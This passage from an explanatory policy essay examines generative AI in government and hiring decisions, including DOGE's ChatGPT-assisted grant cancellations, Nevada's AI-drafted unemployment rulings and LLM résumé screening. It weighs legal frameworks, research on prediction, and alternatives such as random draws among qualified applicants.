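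McDonald saw the model's mistakes but had no power to act on them, so a reviewer can notice errors without being able to prevent their effects. The model's influence on the cancellations is also uncertain. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If about 97% of the grants were going to be cancelled anyway, ChatGPT may have mattered less for choosing them than for giving a reason for each cancellation.

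In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. It would have lacked that authority even if Fox had carefully read every application. An earlier order had already suspended the terminations and stopped the government from spending the money on something else. The rulings could not restore the time people had lost. One plaintiff, Lee Jasperse, lost a fellowship that depended on the grant, and another had taken leave from her teaching job because her grant required it.

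The grantees learned about ChatGPT's role only because they sued. The notices cited the President's agenda and didn't mention AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. The government produced about 3,700 more documents after McMahon ordered it to.

### Draft rulings on unemployment benefits in Nevada

Nevada uses a generative model more carefully. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. The state hired Google to build a system that drafts the ruling from the transcript and evidence. According to Gizmodo, the system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software finds relevant passages in Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals and gives them to the model before it writes. The referee checks the draft and makes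 the decision.

Officials have given different figures for how long a referee's review of the AI's draft takes. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the employment department's chief information officer said that the model needs two minutes and the referee another three to five. A spokesperson later put the review at 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In five minutes, a referee could check that the cited law exists and fits the case, but could not reread the transcript of a hearing, which can last five hours. The referee attended the hearing, though, and so may notice when the draft gets the testimony wrong.

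The state's early claims of success also warrant some caution. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75%. But in early 2026 The Nevada Independent found that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals, and that low accuracy had delayed its introduction. In some tests the model had cited the wrong law or missed some of the documents. The department's director said both problems had been fixed.

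The contract requires the model's decisions to be correct in 90% of cases, as judged by state workers, so up to one draft in ten could be wrong before the referee checks it. Nobody has published the referees' own error rate, so it is unclear whether the checked rulings are better or worse than those referees write alone. The old appeals could help with this comparison, because a referee had already ruled on each one without seeing a draft.

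Referees may also find it awkward to disagree with a draft. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts holds up a process designed to be fast. He offers no evidence from Nevada's referees. Recruiters in a hurry have much the same incentive not to disagree.

No court or official has found that the tool produced a wrong ruling, but nobody seems to have checked. State senator Dina Neal said the state had not reviewed how often the system failed or whether people deferred to it, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Another senator said lawmakers had heard of people who asked to speak to a person during an appeal and couldn't. It isn't clear whether those complaints concern this tool. Neal plans to bring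 an oversight bill in 2027.

### Credit, insurance and medical treatment

There is much less evidence about generative models outside hiring. Lawsuits over denied health insurance claims at UnitedHealth and Cigna concern older predictive systems that produce a number or a yes or no (Cringely, 2026, *the lying machine*). SCHUFA's credit score wasn't generative AI either.

A newer programme might use generative models, but nobody has documented that it does. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to request approval for certain treatments to be sure that Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, will pay. Private companies assess the requests with AI. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that doctors suspect some denials contain details the AI invented, while the companies say that people make the final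 decisions. The digital rights group EFF has sued for records because little is known about the systems. Hospitals in Washington State report longer waits, but a new approval requirement could cause those even without AI.

The law on medical decisions can be stricter than the law on hiring. In 2025, four states passed laws against using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary or to refuse prior authorisation, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). In Arizona, a health care provider must independently review a request before an insurer can deny it.

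### What these cases have in common with hiring

| Decision | Could it be undone? | Did the affected party know about the AI? | Did the reviewer have the source documents? | Was there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Yes, but not the interruption to the work | Mostly not | Probably, but it isn't known whether they read them | For a contract's value, yes; for "munchable", no |
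| Humanities grants | Partly, through the courts | Not until the lawsuit | DOGE had only short descriptions | Often not, because nobody had defined DEI |
| Nevada appeals | Yes, in court, but the money would come late | Unclear, and the state doesn't ask for consent | Yes, and the referee had held the hearing | Usually, though referees may disagree |
| Rejected job applications | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Often not | Only if the recruiter opens the file | For stated requirements, yes; for who would do the job best, rarely |

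The most consistent problem was that the model didn't have the whole file. At the VA it read only the opening pages, at the NEH it read only a short description, and in Nevada's tests it missed some of the documents. The same thing happened with the engineer whose résumé lost half its text in extraction. A model usually answers just as fluently when material is missing, so a reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell.

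An instruction to "find strong candidates" would leave the model to decide what counts as strong, much as DOGE's "munchable" and "relates at all to DEI" left it to decide what counted. DOGE couldn't have measured ChatGPT's accuracy on the grants without first defining DEI. An employer can avoid this problem more easily, because a job description can list requirements that someone can check.

Rejected job applicants, however, are less able to challenge a decision than the NEH grantees were. A scholar whose grant is canceled knows what she has lost, and the grantees had national associations that could sue for them. The government also had to show the court how it had made its decisions, and the Constitution limited the reasons it could use. A rejected applicant may never suspect a mistake, has usually lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and can't rely on the First Amendment against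 a private employer.

The grants and contracts had also been reviewed once already. NEH applications normally pass expert panels, staff and an advisory council before the chair approves them, so ChatGPT's answer could be compared with an earlier human judgement. Employees, whom California protects from dismissal by AI alone, have also been assessed before. Nobody has assessed job applicants before screening, so the model's decision may be the only assessment they receive.

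Nevada's referees come closest to a review that could work in hiring, because they know the case before they see the draft. A recruiter could get some of the same benefit by reading the résumé before looking at the score. But the referees have also heard the claimant answer questions, sometimes for hours, and no employer will question 2,400 applicants that way.

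## Deciding when not to automate

No employer will give each of 2,400 applicants the kind of hearing a Nevada referee gives one claimant, so many will want to leave at least some rejections to software. They can decide whether to do so by answering six questions. The quickest to answer come first, because there is no point in spending days testing a screener the employer isn't allowed to use.

1. Do the law and the developer's terms allow it? If either forbids it, the employer can't reject anyone automatically.
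2. Is there a job-related criterion to test the model against? If nobody can say what would count as a wrong answer, the employer shouldn't use the model for this judgement at all, even as advice.
3. Has the whole screener, as configured, passed tests for this post? If not, people decide until it has.
4. Would anyone notice a false rejection? If not, a person has to read the application first.
5. Can the employer reverse the rejection in time? If someone else will have the job before the applicant can object, review has to come first here too.
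6. Can the employer explain it? If it has no reason that it has checked, it shouldn't send the rejection.

An employer needs to answer yes to six questions before letting AI reject applicants without human review. Most employers will answer no to the first, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all forbid unreviewed rejection in some form. The later questions are for employers that run their own classifier or open model, and for anyone who wants to know how many errors a reviewer will have to catch.

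Employers are most likely to skip the second question. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) calls for organisations to discuss whether a predictive task is legitimate at all, as well as how to build the algorithm. A simple check is to have two recruiters separately mark which of 30 résumés meet the criterion. If they often disagree, a test of the model would mostly measure which recruiter's judgments its outputs match.

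Random checks of rejected applications can change the answer to the fourth question from "no" to a partial "yes", but only if the employer reopens similar cases before filling the job.

### The case against predicting people

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to organisations using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They consider such systems illegitimate by default and would stop many of them before anyone tested them. They want the developers and users of each new system to show that it does no harm, whereas critics currently have to show that it does.

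To illustrate the problem, Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test and a computer's assessment of their accident risk may drive. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences, and accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers fail more often, and some families move house to improve their scores. Those who fail can't find out why. Wang and colleagues think that predictions about job applicants look more acceptable than West Dakota's only because people have got used to them.

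They make seven objections, which translate to hiring roughly as follows:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. An applicant may be likely to leave within a year only because the employer trains new staff badly.
- The employer can't measure what it cares about, so it predicts a stand-in, such as a manager's ratings.
- The people in the training data differ from the people who apply.
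- Much of anyone's future is unpredictable. In medicine, the company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, and a later study measured 0.63.
- Adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the causes of gaps between groups.
- Proper explanations and appeals use up the time that automation saved.
- Applicants learn what the system rewards, and add keywords.

Wang and colleagues examined eight real systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven problems in each. In one of them, the HireVue hiring platform, they found concrete evidence of three problems and partial evidence of the other four. They attribute many of the partial ratings to how little companies disclose.

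How much of this argument applies to a language model depends on what the employer asks the model to do. The argument clearly applies to a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to succeed in the job, but it largely doesn't apply to one that checks whether a résumé shows SQL experience, because that involves no prediction. Systems that copy past recruiters, as Eightfold's Match Score seems to do, fall in between. Wang and colleagues exclude these systems from their definition, but say that such systems inherit every limitation of human judgement except its inconsistency.

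They also accept that hiring needs less justification than, say, jailing people before trial. Private firms have more latitude than the state, a job is an opportunity and not a burden, and a rejected applicant can usually try another employer with different criteria. (The last point weakens if the other employers use the same screener.)

The paper's proposal about the burden of proof seems right for hiring, because applicants have none of the vendor's data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the paper's four authors, says he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders audit whether its hiring tool works, as opposed to whether it is biased (Narayanan 2026, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*).

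### People predict too

Recruiters also predict how applicants will do, and they may be worse at it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement, a subject that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous in 1954. In one analysis of 136 predictions, the mechanical rule was clearly more accurate in 46% and the expert in fewer than 6%, while the two were about equally accurate in the rest. Similarly, Hoffman and colleagues found that managers made worse hires when they made exceptions to a job test.

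Recht thinks the evidence is solid but that the comparison is set up to favor the statistical rule. Meehl's comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes, gives the person and the rule the same machine-readable data, and scores them on average. A rule fitted to past averages will do better on those terms almost by definition. Meehl himself gives an example of what an average can miss. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, while the rule still gives a 90% chance that he goes.

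The engineer whose résumé lost half its text in extraction is a "broken leg" case in this sense. A recruiter who opens the original file can see what happened, but an employer that looks only at average accuracy will hardly notice the error.

The rules that beat human judgment in Meehl's evidence also had a record of how earlier cases turned out, which most language-model screeners lack. His evidence better supports a design in which the model only extracts facts and a simple formula, tested on past hires, combines them. Wang and colleagues themselves note that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning.

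A more modest reply is that a tested model at least treats everyone alike. Hedden and Raghavan call greater consistency "certainly achievable". In a later version of their study, Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews were more structured and consistent than human ones while responding to what each applicant said. But people made the hiring decisions in that study, so the finding applies only to how the AI asked questions.

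Consistency in judging is harder to get. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested models on several versions of the same candidates' résumés, which differed in wording, structure, polish and quality of text extraction but not in qualifications. The model that was best at picking the stronger candidate, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed 29.6% of its pairwise choices when only the presentation changed. Another small model reversed 41.4%. Larger models may well be more consistent. Nobody gave the same résumés to recruiters, who are surely swayed by layout too, so the models can't be compared with people. An employer that wants to claim consistency should therefore run its own applicants' résumés through the screener in several layouts and count the reversals.

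### A ban, safeguards or the law of outcomes

Lawmakers have taken three main positions on rejecting applicants without human review. The engineer's case is a useful test of each, because she is qualified and the software made an ordinary mistake.

| Position | In the words of its supporters | Where it applies | What happens to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, with exceptions | A right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (GDPR) | EU | A recruiter may spot the missing text, if she opens the original file |
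| Permission with safeguards | "A right of challenge with safeguards" (the British regulator) | Britain and, with differences, California and Colorado | She gets a second look if she asks for one |
| Outcome law alone | The practice must be "job related" if it excludes far more of one group (US civil rights law) | Most of the United States | Nothing, unless the fault mainly hits a protected group |

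The best-documented union campaign has focused on employees, not job applicants. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The act stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) describes a broader 2025 bill that would have required notice when employers used such tools in hiring, but required human input only for discipline and dismissal. Neither bill would have required employers to have a person read the applications they rejected.

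Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that it put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. Newsom also wanted to see first how well the state's privacy regulations worked. His position is close to the employers' view that existing law should be given a chance, although California's existing law includes safeguards as well as rules about outcomes.

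He signed the narrower act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Its definition of review is worth copying. An employer that relies primarily on software to fire someone must have a person corroborate the result from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If that person can't, the employer may not use the result, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The same standard for screening would require a recruiter to find the reason for each rejection in the original résumé, so approving a list of 600 names with one click would not qualify.

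Researchers disagree about whether having a person read an application has value in itself. Creel, a critic of algorithmic monoculture, argues that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if her score guarantees that a person will consider her. She thinks people whom every screener shuts out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant can have a chance without getting that far, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They care about who gets the job, and doubt that having an application read does much for someone who doesn't get it.

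They are probably right about the 2,380 applicants who would have lost anyway. But the main use of reading applications is to catch mistakes, and the engineer might have got the job. Outcome law is the weakest of the three positions at catching mistakes, because most of them don't single out a protected group. A ban protects her best if it defines review as strictly as California now does for dismissals. If it counts a bulk click as review, it gives her less than the British rules do, because the employer will believe that it has nothing to offer her.

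### A nursing licence, a graduate scheme and a personality score

A hospital that hires nurses has to check that each applicant has a current licence, and can look up the number in the regulator's register. This is the easiest case for automation. The law requires the licence, so the criterion is beyond dispute, and the hospital can test the check on licences it knows to be valid, lapsed or invented. Ordinary code can do the lookup, and a language model is needed at most to read the number from a scanned certificate. Even in the EU, the exception for sifting out irrelevant applications fits this case better than most.

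Mistakes will still happen. A nurse may have registered under a previous name, typed two digits in the wrong order or qualified so recently that the register doesn't list her yet. But she will know at once that the result is wrong if the email gives the number the hospital checked. The hospital should keep her application open for a week and let her send a correction. Skipping this step can be disastrous even when the facts are simple. Wang and colleagues describe how a Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge.

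Suppose a company receives 2,400 applications for its graduate scheme and wants a model to score them and reject everyone below a cut-off. This could be lawful in Britain with safeguards, but the large developers' terms prohibit it, and the GDPR usually does too. The second question also raises a problem. Most applicants will have the required degree and little work experience, so the score mainly ranks qualified people against each other. That is close to predicting who will do well in the job, which nobody has shown the model can do.

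The screener might pass a test on the stated requirements. It would still fail on the fourth question, because a 21-year-old who gets a standard rejection email won't suspect a mistake, and no recruiter will have seen her file. Time is less of a problem, since a graduate scheme often has many places and a fixed start date. Someone should therefore read the applications that the model would reject before the emails go out. For 2,000 applications, that takes about 67 hours at two minutes each.

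The third employer records interviews and has a model rate each applicant's personality or "culture fit". It should stop at the second question at the latest. OpenAI's terms prohibit classifying people by their personal traits, even with human review. "Culture fit" has no right answer to test the model against, and a reviewer could check the rating only against her own impression.

Such tools have performed poorly when outsiders have managed to test them. Narayanan describes Retorio, a video tool that gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added glasses to the speaker's face or a bookshelf behind him. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from another tool when she answered its questions by reading a Wikipedia article aloud in German. Narayanan thinks such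 tools do harm even if the scores are random and favour no group, because people have to perform for a machine and guess what will raise their scores. He adds that employers mostly use these tools to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them.

The law may not help these applicants much. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) analyses a draft bill that would have barred employers from inferring a worker's personality or emotional state. The draft defined a worker as an employee or contractor, so the ban might not have covered applicants. Lawmakers also seem to have removed it before the governor signed the act, since the National Law Review mentions only bans on inferring protected characteristics and on predicting, and then punishing, the exercise of legal rights. Another new California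 law forbids AI surveillance tools that infer emotions at work, but a job interview may not count as workplace surveillance.

Employers can still use recordings. If a support job requires staff to explain a fault to an angry customer, the employer can record applicants doing that and have people judge the explanation.

### Other ways to deal with 2,400 applications

An employer that can't read every application has alternatives to automatic rejection. They work less well than they sound, and some of them become automatic rejection when time runs out.

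Letting the model advance applicants but never reject them saves little time, because most applicants have to be rejected. In the earlier example, with 200 qualified people among 2,400, the screener would advance 400 and recruiters would still have to read the other 2,000 applications. That saves 13 of 80 hours, and 220 of the 400 people sent to the interview stage would be unqualified. If the 400 then fill all the interview slots, nobody will read the other 2,000 applications.

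Using the model to sort the reading queue is more useful. Suppose 200 of 2,400 applicants are qualified, and recruiters have 20 hours, enough to read 600 files. They will find at least 180 of the qualified applicants if they read in the model's order, but only about 50 if they read in random order. If they stop there, however, the other 1,800 applicants are rejected because of their rank, without anyone reading their files. Sorting is therefore safe only if recruiters eventually read every file, and its benefit is then that strong applicants hear back sooner.

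The employer could instead limit how many applications it receives. If it closes the vacancy after 600, recruiters can read them all, but only the fastest applicants are considered, which favours people with software that applies in bulk. A limit per person, such as three applications to the same employer each year, seems fairer. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people who can send many applications tend to be wealthier, and a limit per person would reduce their advantage.

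Work samples, which are short tasks taken from the job, give better evidence than a résumé. But a half-hour task for 2,400 applicants takes up 1,200 hours of their time, almost all of it spent by people who won't be hired, and those who work at home can give the task to a chatbot. It makes more sense to give work samples only to shortlisted applicants and supervise them.

The remaining option is a lottery. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, arguing that nobody can predict success accurately enough to rank them. For the graduate scheme, the company could put its few firm requirements on the application form, check them with ordinary code and let applicants correct mistakes, as the hospital does. If 1,800 qualify, it could draw 600 applications at random, which recruiters could read properly in 20 hours. Everyone who qualifies would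 have a one-in-three chance of having their application read, and the company could email the others a short, true reason for their rejection.

The philosopher John Broome held that people with equal claims to something should get equal chances of it, and that those with slightly weaker claims should still get some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness calls for a random draw here, because applicants differ in merit and perhaps the jobs should simply go to the best. Their objection is a good one if the employer can tell who the best are. The company could find out by having a model score the 600 drawn applications without showing anyone the results. If recruiters invite high and low scorers equally often, the score doesn't track anything they value, and the company has lost little by using the draw. If they invite far more of the high scorers, the draw is probably excluding good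 applicants, and the company should pay for more reading.

A random draw also rejects applicants without anyone considering their case, so a European employer should take legal advice before relying on one. But the rejection isn't based on a claim about the applicant that could be false, and losing one draw doesn't make an applicant more likely to lose the next.
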